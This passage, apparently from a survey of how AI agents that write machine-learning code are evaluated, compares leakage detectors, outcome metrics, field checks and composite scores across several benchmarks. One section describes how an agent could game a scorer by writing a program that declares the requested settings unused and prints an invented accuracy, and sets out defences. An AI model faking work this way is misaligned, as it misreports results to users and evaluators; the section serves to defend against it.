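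Trofimova and colleagues used a static analysis tool to look for leakage in the programs that agents wrote for ML²B. The tool examines code without running it and reports lines that could mix training and test data. It flagged fewer than 10% of the programs written in the benchmark's modular format, and 4% remained after they excluded known kinds of false positive. One kind occurs when a program calls the same preprocessing function on the training data and then on the test data. The tool links the two calls even though no information passes between them.

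That 4% is probably lower than the rate for ordinary agent code. To make leakage less likely, Trofimova and colleagues designed the modular format to require separate functions for training, preparing the prediction data and predicting, and the harness supplies the prediction data only after training has finished. GNN-AutoGL's free-form programs don't have this safeguard.

Ovcharenko and colleagues often saw agents join the training and test tables and preprocess them together. They suspect that language models learned this from Kaggle code, whose writers only need to do well on one fixed test set. They could find only one public collection of agent-written programs, and in it they identified three leaky examples from AIDE and three from another system, CatDB. They describe the search as superficial, so it shows that the problem exists in published agent pipelines but not how common it is.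 A proper count is difficult because most benchmarks don't release the programs that agents write.

Programs can also run without doing their task. Morabito and Wu (2025), in *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, used language models to prepare data, convert a trained model and write the code to run it on a small Arduino device. Some of the final programs compiled but never called the trained model, and one read a colour sensor instead of classifying anything. Some data-preparation scripts printed a success message and a file name without saving the file. The harness moved on to the next step, which failed. With GPT-4o, between 15% and 30% of the device programs compiled, ran and did the task, depending on how the prompt arranged the same instructions. Morabito and Wu don't report how many of the rest failed silently.

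People make these mistakes too. Meijer, Ohl and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Lost in the Woods?*, checked Kaggle notebooks that use random forests, which are classifiers made of many decision trees. Between 12% and 18% had at least one silent fault, but the 11 fault types include using far more trees than necessary, which wastes time without making the predictions wrong. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, cites a count of 648 published papers with data leakage across 30 scientific fields.

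#### Common leaks and costly leaks

The leaks that people find most easily may matter least. Roth gives average effects from a companion study of 2,047 datasets, measured in AUC, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1:

| Leak | Average rise in measured AUC |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing before the split | At most 0.005 |
| Training on evaluation data | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Repeated use of the test set to choose a model | 0.040 |

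The joint preprocessing that worried both Trofimova and Ovcharenko belongs in the first row. An average can hide bad cases, and these results are for tabular data, where changing one row doesn't affect its neighbours. Still, a user can learn little from a leakage rate alone about how far to distrust the accuracy.

Leaks that involve the labels can be much worse. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that built new features from the answer column in a Kaggle competition. Its validation accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8%, but its test accuracy fell from 80.3% to 73.4% because the answers weren't available for the test data. A GNN program could do the same by giving each document a feature for the share of its neighbours in each class. If it computed these shares from all of Cora's labels, test accuracy would rise too, because the program can read the test labels that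 come with Cora.

### Detectors and their limits

#### Static analysis

Meijer and colleagues' tool, dille, uses static analysis to find more than a wrong number in a dictionary. It first rewrites the program in a uniform style, for example by moving code from the programmer's own functions into the main script and splitting chained calls into separate lines. It then traces each variable to draw a graph of the pipeline, from loading the data to making predictions, and checks the pipeline against 46 rules.

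One rule requires the same preprocessing for training and test data. In one notebook, the programmer fitted an encoder, which turns words into numbers, on the training data and then again on the validation data. "Yes" could therefore become 1 in one table and 0 in the other. The program ran, but the model received inconsistently encoded inputs.

Some rules need facts about the data, such as how many examples each class has. The tool can take these from a stored summary, so it works even when the data is confidential, and it finishes in under a second. When it reports a fault, it is right 91% of the time, but this precision figure doesn't measure how many faults it misses. The rules apply only to random forests. A version for GNNs would need its own rules, such as requiring a program to switch to evaluation mode before predicting, and it couldn't easily follow data through a library like AutoGL,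 which does most of the work internally.

False alarms become a bigger problem when faults are rare. Roth puts the accuracy of the tool that Trofimova and colleagues used at 92.9% on the three kinds of leakage it looks for. Suppose it is equally accurate on leaky and clean programs, and 40 programs in 1,000 leak. It would flag about 37 of the leaky programs and 68 of the 960 clean ones, so only about a third of its reports would be correct. An evaluator who deducted points for every report would mostly penalize clean programs. These hypothetical proportions are close to what Trofimova and colleagues saw, with roughly 10% flagged and 4% left after the exclusions.

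#### Rules that must hold while the program runs

A runtime invariant is a condition that should be true in every correct run. For example, the weights should change during training, the training, validation and test masks shouldn't overlap, and two predictions from the same data should be identical in evaluation mode. A harness can test these conditions as the program runs, however the code is written. Someone has to think of the conditions first, although tools such as TrainCheck can infer some of them from programs that train correctly.

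Cora is small enough that the harness can also run the program twice with the same random seed, shuffling the test labels in the stored dataset between runs. Shuffling them shouldn't affect a correct program's training, so the final weights should be the same. If they differ, the program has used test labels to train, to build features or to choose when to stop. The printed accuracy should drop to about the level of guessing. If it barely changes, the program isn't measuring accuracy on the test documents.

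This experiment works only if the program gives the same result every time it runs, and some operations on graphics cards don't, even with a fixed seed. It also can't detect leaks that don't involve labels, so checking whether a link-prediction program has test edges in its graph requires comparing the edge lists separately. For larger datasets, the second training run may take too much compute.

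#### Agents that check for leakage

Nam and colleagues' agent, MLE-STAR, uses a second language-model agent to check each program for leaks before it runs. The checker extracts the data-preparation code and, if it finds a leak, rewrites that code and puts it back. In one example, the original program filled in missing ages with the median of the training and test tables combined. The corrected version computed the median from the training table alone and used it to fill in both tables.

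A language model can recognise leaks that no rule describes, but Nam and colleagues don't report how many leaks the checker misses or how often it changes correct code. The checker reads only the data preparation, so it would miss a program that prepares its data properly and then picks the model with the best test accuracy. An evaluator would use such a checker only to report leaks, not fix them, because a score should reflect the agent's own program.

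MLE-STAR has another checker that catches a different silent error, ignoring part of the data. In a materials competition, the agent had loaded the main table but not the files with each atom's position. Using those files cut the prediction error from 0.0591 to 0.0559. The equivalent mistake on Cora is to load the words and ignore the citations. An evaluator could detect this by deleting the citation edges and seeing whether the predictions change.

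#### Libraries that refuse invalid steps

Roth's library instead rejects leaky programs as they run. The `split` function divides the data and records which rows belong to which part. The `fit` function trains only on data that `split` has registered, and it rejects the test rows. A programmer can call `evaluate` on the validation data as often as necessary, but a second call to `assess` on the same test data fails with an error, so the program can't use the test data to choose between models.

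The library can't detect a leak that was in the data from the start, such as a column that holds the answer under another name, and it doesn't cover changes a programmer makes to the features before calling `split`. Its memory also lasts only one session, so an agent that reruns its program after each repair may start a new session every time and could then use the test set again. Roth leaves it to a later study to test whether people make fewer mistakes with the library.

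The current design also doesn't suit Cora, because a function that rejects all test rows would block the standard way of training a GCN. A graph version would have to hide only the test labels, or the test edges if the task is link prediction. A benchmark could then require agents to use this version, just as GNN-AutoGL requires AutoGL.

### Programs that satisfy the checks on purpose

All of these faults can be honest mistakes, but an agent can also write a program to get a high score without doing the work. For GNN-AutoGL, the simplest such program would define a dictionary with all the requested values, never use it, and print a made-up accuracy without training anything. The program would exit normally, and a scorer that read the declared values would give it full marks. The benchmark doesn't score the accuracy, so the printed number wouldn't have to be plausible.

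An agent that knows the scoring rule may be tempted to submit fake code, because a fake that runs can get full marks while a real attempt that crashes gets none. Nothing suggests that GraphTeam did this in 2024. Li and colleagues didn't train its models on the benchmark's score, and its instructions to the coding agent don't mention how the scoring works. The risk is greater for an agent whose developers use a score like this as a training reward, because training then strengthens whatever behavior raises the score.

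If a fake program scored full marks on the validation problems, GraphTeam could store it and offer it for all 200 test problems, so a single fake could do a lot of damage. Reviewing that one stored program by hand would take little work and would protect the whole run.

#### Defences

The most direct defence is to score what the program did instead of what is written in its code. The harness can require a saved model and a prediction for each test document, then compute the accuracy itself from labels that the program can't read. Anyone can download Cora with its labels, so the test labels have to be removed from the copy in the sandbox. Morabito and Wu recommend similar measures against accidental failures, including checks that an output file exists and that the program calls the trained model.

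The harness can also make a change that the agent doesn't expect. If it shuffles the training labels, a network that trains on them will lose almost all of its accuracy, while a program that prints a fixed number will print the same one. Doubling the hidden dimension in the hyper-parameter dictionary should produce a larger model, and if it doesn't, the code isn't using the dictionary's value to build the model. Both tests would catch these faults whether or not they were deliberate, so the evaluator doesn't need to work out what the agent intended.

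The scorer also needs protection, so it should run in a separate process, with its files and reference values where the agent can't read or change them. Trofimova and colleagues grade programs in a separate container, partly so that a faulty or malicious program can't leak the evaluation data. Keeping the exact checks secret helps for a while, but an agent that gets a score after each attempt can gradually work out what earns points.

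Agents that work together could copy a fake program from one another. An evaluator can keep agents from seeing one another's attempts, or remove rejected programs from any shared memory. A human should also read a random sample of the programs with full marks, because automatic checks do not flag them.

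## What accuracy metrics show and what they miss

Together, the run check and the field check show whether the agent followed the specification. Of the accuracy metrics, answer accuracy shows whether the agent gave the right answer, and test accuracy shows whether it produced a good model. An evaluator can compute test accuracy from predictions and labels alone, whatever method the agent used.

A model can be accurate without meeting the user's specification. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) trained several types of GNN with the same procedure and searched for the best settings for each. Averaged over Cora and CiteSeer, the best GCN had 64 hidden units and a dropout of 0.8. If a user asks for a dropout of 0.6 and the agent uses 0.8, the agent has not followed the specification, but its model may be more accurate. A benchmark that ranks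 programs by test accuracy would then place the agent's program above one that used the requested dropout.

### Different programs, similar accuracy

*NAS-Bench-Graph* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection of evidence on how GNN designs affect accuracy. It records the results of training 26,206 architectures, which took about 8,000 GPU hours, so that other researchers don't have to repeat the training. Each architecture arranges four operations in one of nine patterns. An operation can be a GCN layer, a GAT layer, one of five other graph layers, an ordinary layer that ignores the edges, or a pass-through. The collection covers nine datasets with three random seeds each, although only 2,021 of the architectures were feasible on the largest dataset, a graph of proteins.

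On Cora, about 1,310 architectures, the top 5%, have a test accuracy of at least 80.63%. Five search methods, each allowed to see the results of 2% of the architectures, found ones that averaged between 81.8% and 82.3%. More than a thousand architectures come within two points of the best of those averages, so an evaluator who knows only that an agent's model scored 81% can't tell which one the agent built.

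Pairs of architectures that differed in only one or two choices also had much closer accuracies than pairs picked at random. An agent that uses one wrong layer type makes this kind of small change. Parameter counts varied far more between architectures than the accuracy of the better ones did, so counting parameters is often a better way to tell designs apart.

Qin and colleagues used the same hyper-parameters for every architecture on a given dataset, with 256 hidden units and a dropout of 0.7 on Cora, so their results don't show how a wrong dropout affects accuracy. The best source on that is *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which averages 100 runs per setting. In its experiments, removing dropout from a 2-layer GCN lowered accuracy on Cora by 1.7 points. In *Partial Graph Reasoning for Neural Network Regularization* (2021), the difference was 0.2 points.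 Both experiments removed dropout completely, so using a dropout of 0.5 instead of 0.6 probably matters less.

The table sets these effects beside those of other departures from a request for a 2-layer GCN on Cora:

| What the program does | Accuracy as requested (%) | Accuracy with the change (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a GAT | 81.5 | 81.8 | Shchur and colleagues |
| Omits dropout | 83.1 | 82.9 | *Partial Graph Reasoning for Neural Network Regularization* |
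| Omits dropout | 82.4 | 80.7 | *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* |
| Adds batch normalization | 82.4 | 69.9 | *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* |
| Ignores the citations | 81.5 | 58.2 | Shchur and colleagues |
| Uses 16 layers | 82.4 | 21.8 | *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* |

Test accuracy easily exposes the last three changes but not the wrong model type, because the GAT does slightly better than the GCN. Checking only the fields can also miss a harmful change. The GNN-AutoGL request doesn't include batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network, so an agent could add it, lose 12.5 points of accuracy and still get full marks.

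The size of such effects depends on the dataset. *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines* (2024) reports that removing normalization made little difference on small graphs but lowered the score of one type of GNN by 4.8 points on the protein graph. An evaluator who uses Cora to decide how large a drop is suspicious can't apply the same threshold to other datasets.

A program can even reach the usual accuracy without training a GNN. In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) mixed each document's words with those of its neighbours twice, using the GCN's mixing step without any weights, and then fitted a simple linear classifier. This classifier labelled 82.0% of Cora's test documents correctly, though a different standard classifier did substantially worse on the same mixed features. A user would expect 82.0% from a properly trained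 GCN, so the accuracy alone would not reveal that the program contains no GCN. The field check would at least detect that.

### How many runs it takes to notice a wrong dropout

Random variation between runs makes small effects harder to detect. For a GCN on Cora, the standard deviation between runs was 0.33 points in *Bag of Tricks for Training Deeper Graph Neural Networks* and 0.5 in *Partial Graph Reasoning for Neural Network Regularization*. Shchur and colleagues measured 0.8 on the standard split and 0.7 on another split of the same size.

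Suppose the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.7 points and a wrong dropout lowers the average accuracy by $\delta = 0.5$ points. An evaluator wants to compare runs with the right and wrong settings, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real difference. The number of runs needed for each setting is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.7^2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.5^2} \approx 31$$

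The two $z$ values are points on the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen false-alarm rate and power. The total is 62 runs to detect one wrong number that a field check can read from the program. Other combinations give very different totals:

| Standard deviation (points) | Effect of the wrong setting (points) | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 31 |
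| 0.7 | 0.2 | 193 |
| 1.3 | 0.5 | 107 |

A benchmark normally runs each program once. Given the figures in the worked example, the program with the wrong dropout would then print the higher accuracy about 31% of the time.

The extra runs are practical on Cora. Qin and colleagues report an average training time of 5.8 seconds, so 62 runs would take about six minutes. On the protein graph, where training took 50 minutes, they would take more than two days. Even after all the runs, the evaluator would learn only that the two programs differ in accuracy, and would have to read the code to find out which setting is responsible.

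The choice of split adds more variation. The last row of the table uses 1.3 points, the standard deviation Shchur and colleagues found over 100 random splits of Cora. The same type of GCN averaged 81.9% on the standard split and 79.0% on another, a difference almost six times as large as the assumed effect of the wrong dropout. GAT beat GCN on the standard split but lost to it on the other. *Learning Pseudo-Riemannian Manifolds for Heterophilic Graphs via Graph Signature* (2026) reports that accuracy on five other graph datasets varied by 0.56 to 1.00 points between splits, but by only 0.25 to 0.50 points between seeds on a fixed split.

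GNN-AutoGL lets each agent choose its own data split, so differences in the accuracies that agents print would reflect the splits as well as any effect of their settings. An evaluator can remove much of the variation due to splits by running two agents' programs on the same splits and comparing their accuracies on each one. *GraphNetz* (2026), a system for benchmarking GNNs, uses paired tests and ten fixed seeds.

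Even with fixed seeds, a correct program may not reproduce an exact accuracy. *GraphNetz* reports that resetting every random number generator makes its runs repeatable on a fixed set of software, but this isn't guaranteed for other programs. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024), researchers trained the same GNN on Cora 1,000 times. The runs differed only in the order in which the graphics card added certain numbers, which affects rounding. All 1,000 models ended up with different weights, although they performed about equally well. A scorer that required a particular accuracy to several decimal places could fail a correct program because of these rounding differences alone.

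### When a fault raises the accuracy

A wrong setting usually lowers accuracy a little, if it changes it at all. Data leakage raises it, and every field can still be correct. Suppose an honest program classifies 80% of Cora's 1,000 test documents correctly. A second program has the same settings but trains on the labels of some test documents, and the network learns to classify all of those correctly. If $s$ is the share of test documents that leaked, the second program's expected accuracy is

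$$0.80 + 0.20\,s$$

Leaking 25 documents adds half a point to the accuracy, enough to hide the wrong dropout in the earlier example. Leaking 100 brings it to 82%, which looks like a good GCN. The accuracy becomes suspicious only when the leak is large enough to push it to 95% or more. Both programs pass the run check and get full marks on the field check. An evaluator who ranked them by printed accuracy would prefer the faulty one.

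Computing the accuracy from hidden labels, already a defence against fake programs, prevents this kind of leak too.

### GNN-CB: scoring predictions on hidden labels

The 18 competitions in GNN-CB include classifying molecules, street networks, Bitcoin transactions and brain scans, and predicting missing citations. Sixteen are broadly classification tasks, which the benchmark scores with accuracy, F1 (a combination of precision and recall) or AUC. The other two involve predicting a number, such as a person's age from a brain scan.

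Most of the data comes from public sources, so a language model may have seen published solutions or even the labels. Hossen and colleagues therefore changed many of the datasets by adding noise, drawing new splits or turning ordinary tables into graphs. In Cora, they added random noise to the word features but left the citations unchanged. A program with its own copy of Cora could probably use the citations to match the documents and look up their labels, so the rule against downloading anything is an important safeguard.

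#### The human participants

Between 13 and 17 people attempted each task. All had co-authored the benchmark, which drew on early-career researchers at universities in several countries. Each designed one competition and entered about 14 of the others. For each task they had three hours of processor time, five training runs for tuning and one final submission. They had to use GNNs and could ask a language model only for minor help that revealed nothing about the task.

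The best human score is harder to beat on some tasks than on others. On the noisy version of Cora, human scores ranged from 15.3% to 74.2% and averaged 55.1%. Shchur and colleagues got 74.4% on ordinary Cora with label propagation, a simple method that spreads the known labels along the citations and ignores the words in the papers. The splits differ, but noise in the words wouldn't affect that method, so 74.2% is probably not hard to beat.

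#### The results

Hossen and colleagues compare each model with the best human on each task. The next table shows the average gap over the 16 classification tasks, along with accuracy on Cora. Averaging accuracy, F1 and AUC together is crude, but the differences between models are large.

| Model | Average gap to the best human (points) | Accuracy on noisy Cora (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −7.5 | 55.1 |
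| Claude Opus 4.6 | −9.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | −11.2 | 69.7 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | −11.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Codex | −13.2 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −13.3 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4 Pro | −19.9 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | −25.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | −26.4 | 80.0 |

Cora alone is a poor measure of how good these models are. The model with the best average came last on it, and the model with the worst average came second. The 26.5-point difference between the two Claude models is far too large to come from different random seeds in otherwise identical GCNs, so the models must have written substantially different programs.

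The average gap between the models and the best human ranged across tasks from 1.3 points for detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions to 24.8 for detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The models also did worse relative to people on the tasks the benchmark classes as hard. In the brain-scan task, the best human's age predictions were off by 5.0 years on average, and the best model's by 5.5.

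Of the 162 combinations of model and task, 19 equalled or beat the best human. Hossen and colleagues conclude that language models rarely match top human performance. This is a demanding standard, because it compares one attempt by one model with the best of at least 13 people. When the best of the nine models is compared with the best human on each task, the models win seven of the 18 tasks, tie two and lose nine. Average humans also beat average models on 10 of the 16 classification tasks. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

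The protocol also gave people an advantage over seven of the models. A person could check validation scores and tune over five runs. For the seven models that weren't running as agents, the harness accepted the first program that produced a valid prediction file. These models received error messages from failed attempts but no scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Codex ran as agents that could inspect the files and run code themselves.

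#### How reliable the scores are

Some of the hidden test sets are very small. The one for recognizing diabetic eye disease has only 15 graphs, so one more correct prediction could change a score by several points. Five models tied with the best human on this task at 83.0, and these ties make up more than a quarter of the 19 successes.

The same task also shows how an outcome metric can expose a useless model. Llama and Qwen both scored 40.0. A program that labels every retina healthy would get this score if the test set has 10 healthy retinas and 5 diseased ones, as the proportions in the full dataset suggest. The benchmark averages the F1 scores for the two classes, which would be 0.8 for healthy and 0 for diseased. Plain accuracy would be 67%, making the program look much better. Such a program would also pass a field check if its settings were correct.

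The paper also gives two different figures for the best human score on the Bitcoin task, 80.6 in one table and 89.1 in another. The higher figure is probably a copying error, since it matches the one for the citation task, but if it were right, the number of successes would fall from 19 to 17. The results table labels the scores for four tasks as validation or out-of-fold scores (scores on data held out from training), although according to the text, every score comes from the hidden test sets.

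#### Finding the cause of a low score

The scores alone don't show what went wrong, so Hossen and colleagues had to find the causes of the 20 severe failures by hand. Open-weight models produced 17 of them. These models failed severely on 27% of their classification attempts, compared with 4% for proprietary models. Llama and Qwen account for 11 of the 17, so the difference may come more from those two models than from open weights.

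### AgentHPOBench: choosing hyper-parameters

GNN-AutoGL gives the agent its hyper-parameters, and GNN-CB mixes the choice of hyper-parameters with everything else that affects accuracy. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests that choice separately. Its 30 tasks come from published research code in seven subject areas, including language, images and graphs. The agent starts with working code and can change only certain settings, while the dataset, the split and the evaluation code stay fixed.

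The harness first trains a model with baseline settings. The agent reads the result and the training logs, proposes new settings, sees how they perform and tries again, for five rounds in total. In the main experiment, each run uses about 10% of the normal training budget. Only the fifth round's result counts, so an agent that finds excellent settings in round two and then abandons them gets no credit for them.

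For each task, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{final result} - \text{baseline result}}{\text{published result} - \text{baseline result}}$$

Huai and colleagues reverse metrics where lower is better before scoring, and they limit the score to the range from −1 to 1. If the baseline accuracy is 78% and the published accuracy is 82%, an agent that finishes at 81% scores 0.75. An agent that finishes at 70% would score −2, which is raised to −1.

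| Agent or method | Average score | Tasks improved (%) | Score on the two graph tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.407 | 76.7 | 0.877 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.305 | 66.7 | 0.281 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.175 | 63.3 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.148 | 60.0 | −0.302 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 0.110 | 56.7 | −1.000 |
| BOHB variant (no language model) | 0.018 | 45.6 | −0.824 |
| Random search | −0.034 | 48.9 | −0.463 |

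The best agents clearly did better than random search and BOHB, an established method that chooses hyper-parameters using earlier results. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could read task descriptions and logs while the conventional methods received only settings and scores. Five rounds are also very few for a method that must learn from scores alone. Even with these advantages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished below or level with the baseline on 7 of the 30 tasks.

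Much of Qwen3-32B's success depended on seeing the results of its intermediate runs. When Huai and colleagues hid those results, its average score dropped from 0.148 to 0.052.

The graph scores are too uncertain to support a ranking. They average only two tasks, and three agents received the minimum score on both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's graph score fell from 0.877 with the small training budget to 0.502 with the full one, although its overall average rose to 0.472. With the small budget and a different harness, Claude Code, its graph score was 0.518.

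Random variation also affects these scores. In the example with a baseline of 78% and a published result of 82%, a standard deviation of 0.7 points per run would give the score a standard deviation of about 0.25. A change with no real effect would beat the baseline about half the time. Huai and colleagues ran the conventional methods and the models they could run themselves with three seeds, but tested the commercial agents only once.

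### When to score the outcome and when to check the settings

Outcome metrics such as test accuracy work with any method. An agent can write its own GCN, choose an unfamiliar library or find an approach that the benchmark's designers didn't think of, and the evaluator doesn't need a parser for it. These metrics also reflect faults that nobody listed in advance, such as missing edges in a graph. If the user only wants the best predictions, a score based on hidden labels is closer to what they care about than a check against any list of settings.

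Checking the settings matters most when the user needs those exact settings. Suppose a researcher wants to know how dropout affects a GCN and asks an agent to train models with rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, but a bug makes every model use 0.5. All four accuracies look normal and nearly equal, so the researcher may conclude that dropout has no effect. The researcher can't detect the bug from the accuracies without knowing what they should be, but comparing the rates used with the rates requested would reveal it.

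Checking a setting also takes little compute and shows the developer what to fix, while an accuracy of 79% could come from a wrong setting, an unlucky seed or a different split. However, the check covers only the settings that someone chose to specify, and it relies on the specification being sensible.

The table shows which faults each metric would detect for a 2-layer GCN on Cora. The field check reads the dataset, model, hidden dimension and dropout from the code. The answer check accepts an accuracy within two points of a reference value from the standard split. "Printed accuracy" is the number the agent's program reports, and a low value suggests a fault. For the last column, the evaluator fixes the split and computes accuracy from labels that the program can't access.

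| Fault | Run check | Field check | Answer check | Printed accuracy | Hidden labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash before any predictions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dropout of 0.5 instead of 0.6 | No | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| GAT instead of GCN | No | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| CiteSeer instead of Cora | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct dropout in the code, none in the network | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
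| 16 layers instead of 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citations ignored | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a few test labels | No | No | Rarely | No | Prevented |
| Training on all test labels | No | No | Yes | No | Prevented |
| Invented but plausible accuracy | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| No fault, but an unusual split | No | No | False alarm | False alarm | Prevented |

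## Combining the checks and reporting the result

No check in that table catches every fault, so evaluators usually run several and then decide how to report the results. They can require a program to pass every check, add up the results with weights, or report each result separately. This choice can turn a score of 20% into one below 1% and change which agent ranks first.

### Requiring everything at once

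*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 tasks built from 51 AI research papers. The agent gets a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the important scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model, o3-mini, first searches the agent's logs for cheating, such as opening the original paper or inventing data. It then grades the design, the implementation and the conclusion against the paper's own. A separate program runs the code in a clean container.

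The table shows four of the seven agent-model combinations tested. All four use the OpenHands agent. The last two rows require every part to be right.

| Score (%) | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 18.4 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| Implementation | 20.3 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 19.5 |
| Conclusion | 21.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 15.7 |
| Code runs | 15.0 | 33.2 | 9.3 | 26.8 |
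| Right implementation that runs | 2.9 | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Design, implementation and conclusion | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All of these, and the code runs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Kon and colleagues also added the conditions one at a time, for the tasks whose code they ran. The average score was 20.6% with only the cheating check. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be right, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. The last condition lowered the score by only about 0.2 percentage points because few attempts had passed the others. It was demanding on its own, since no model in the table produced running code more than a third of the time.

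A joint score this low is a poor basis for ranking agents. Kon and colleagues rank them by the last row, which puts o3-mini above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but o3-mini succeeded on only about two of 420 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on about one of 235. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about five times as likely as o3-mini to produce a correct implementation that runs, and that comparison is based on far more successes.

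The conditions also have to be checked on the same tasks. On reinforcement-learning tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.0% when design, implementation and conclusion all had to be right, and 3.0% when the code also had to run. Adding a condition can't raise the score on the same set of tasks, so the two percentages must have different denominators, presumably because Kon and colleagues ran only some of the programs.

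They argue that joint scores are more reliable because they vary less, but the scores vary less partly because they are close to zero. A yes-or-no score with an average of 20% has a standard deviation of 40 points, twice its average. At an average of 1%, the standard deviation falls to 10 points but is ten times the average. Their better argument is that a joint score gives no credit for a plausible conclusion without a sound experiment behind it, or for mock code that runs.

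Requiring programs to pass every check should lower the pass rate much less on a task like the Cora request. If each of four checks has a 95% pass rate, between 80% and 95% of programs pass all four, depending on how often the same programs fail more than one.

### Adding scores together

Pipeline-building systems have to run reliably and produce good models. *AutoML-Agent* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2024), for example, reports a higher success rate than earlier systems across seven kinds of task, and good performance from the resulting models. A weighted composite combines the two qualities into one number.

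*Data Interpreter* (2024) gives each required step 2 points if it succeeds as specified, 1 if it succeeds but departs from the specification, and 0 if it is missing or fails. The completion rate is the total divided by the maximum possible. If the Cora request counts as five steps and the agent builds a working GCN whose only error is the wrong dropout, the completion rate is 9/10. The "comprehensive score" is a weighted sum of this rate and the model's performance.

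*VDSAgents* (2025) adapts this scheme, replacing the completion rate with the share of attempts that produce a valid pipeline. With equal weights, the composite is

$$\text{CS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{VS} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ANPS}$$

where VS is the share of valid attempts and ANPS is the average normalised performance of the valid ones. The trouble with a sum is that a high value in one half makes up for a low value in the other. Suppose one agent's programs always run but ignore the citations in Cora, with a test accuracy of 58%. Its composite is (1 + 0.58)/2 = 0.79. Another agent trains a proper GCN with 82% accuracy three times out of four and crashes the fourth time. Its composite is (0.75 + 0.82)/2 = 0.785, slightly lower, although the first agent never builds the right model.

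Multiplying the two parts gives 0.58 and 0.615, which reverses the order. The product is also easier to interpret, because it is the average performance over all attempts when a failed attempt counts as zero. GNN-AutoGL's partial credit works this way. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also counts every scheduled attempt, and it gives a joint score of zero to an agent with no valid runs, whose average over valid runs would be undefined.

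*VDSAgents* repeats each experiment until it has five valid outputs. The last attempt is therefore always a success, so dividing five by the number of attempts slightly overstates the true success rate on average. If the fifth success comes on the eighth attempt, this estimate is 5/8, or 62.5%. Leaving out the final attempt gives the unbiased estimate, 4/7, or 57.1%.

Some evaluators don't let a high score on one check make up for a low score on another. *SQBench* (2026) subtracts a penalty for risky behaviour from the agent's completion score, but ranks agents by strict passes, which require full completion and no penalty. It fixes the weights for its three groups of tasks in advance and publishes the unweighted rate too, so readers can see whether the weights affect the result. *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks* (2025) reports four measures without combining them: whether the agent made a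 submission, whether the submission was valid, how many constraints it met and how its result ranked.

When a GNN request states its settings, test accuracy shouldn't be added to the other check results, because higher accuracy can't make up for a wrong setting.

### Strict and partial test scores

*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports both a strict score and a partial one. Its 212 tasks ask an agent to change real machine-learning software, for example by adding a data check or recording details of a trained model. Each task has fail-to-pass tests, which cover the new behaviour, and pass-to-pass tests, which cover existing behaviour that the agent shouldn't break. Tran and colleagues also wrote a correct solution and a plausible but faulty one for each task, and accepted the task only if its tests distinguished between the two.

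Twenty-five tasks were kept for development, and six agents were tested on the other 187. The base agent is a simpler program that generates and runs code.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed (%) | 95% interval | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31.2 | 25.0 to 43.1 | 68.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.4 | 15.7 to 25.8 | 52.9 |
| Base agent | GPT-5.5 | 16.9 | 8.6 to 25.9 | 47.9 |
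| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 8.6 to 24.4 | 52.3 |
| Base agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5 | 7.8 to 24.9 | 39.2 |
| Base agent | GPT-5.2 | 13.4 | 8.8 to 21.9 | 31.4 |

The tasks have about seven tests each. If Codex passed each test independently 68.7% of the time, it would complete only 7% of the tasks. It completed 31.2%, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

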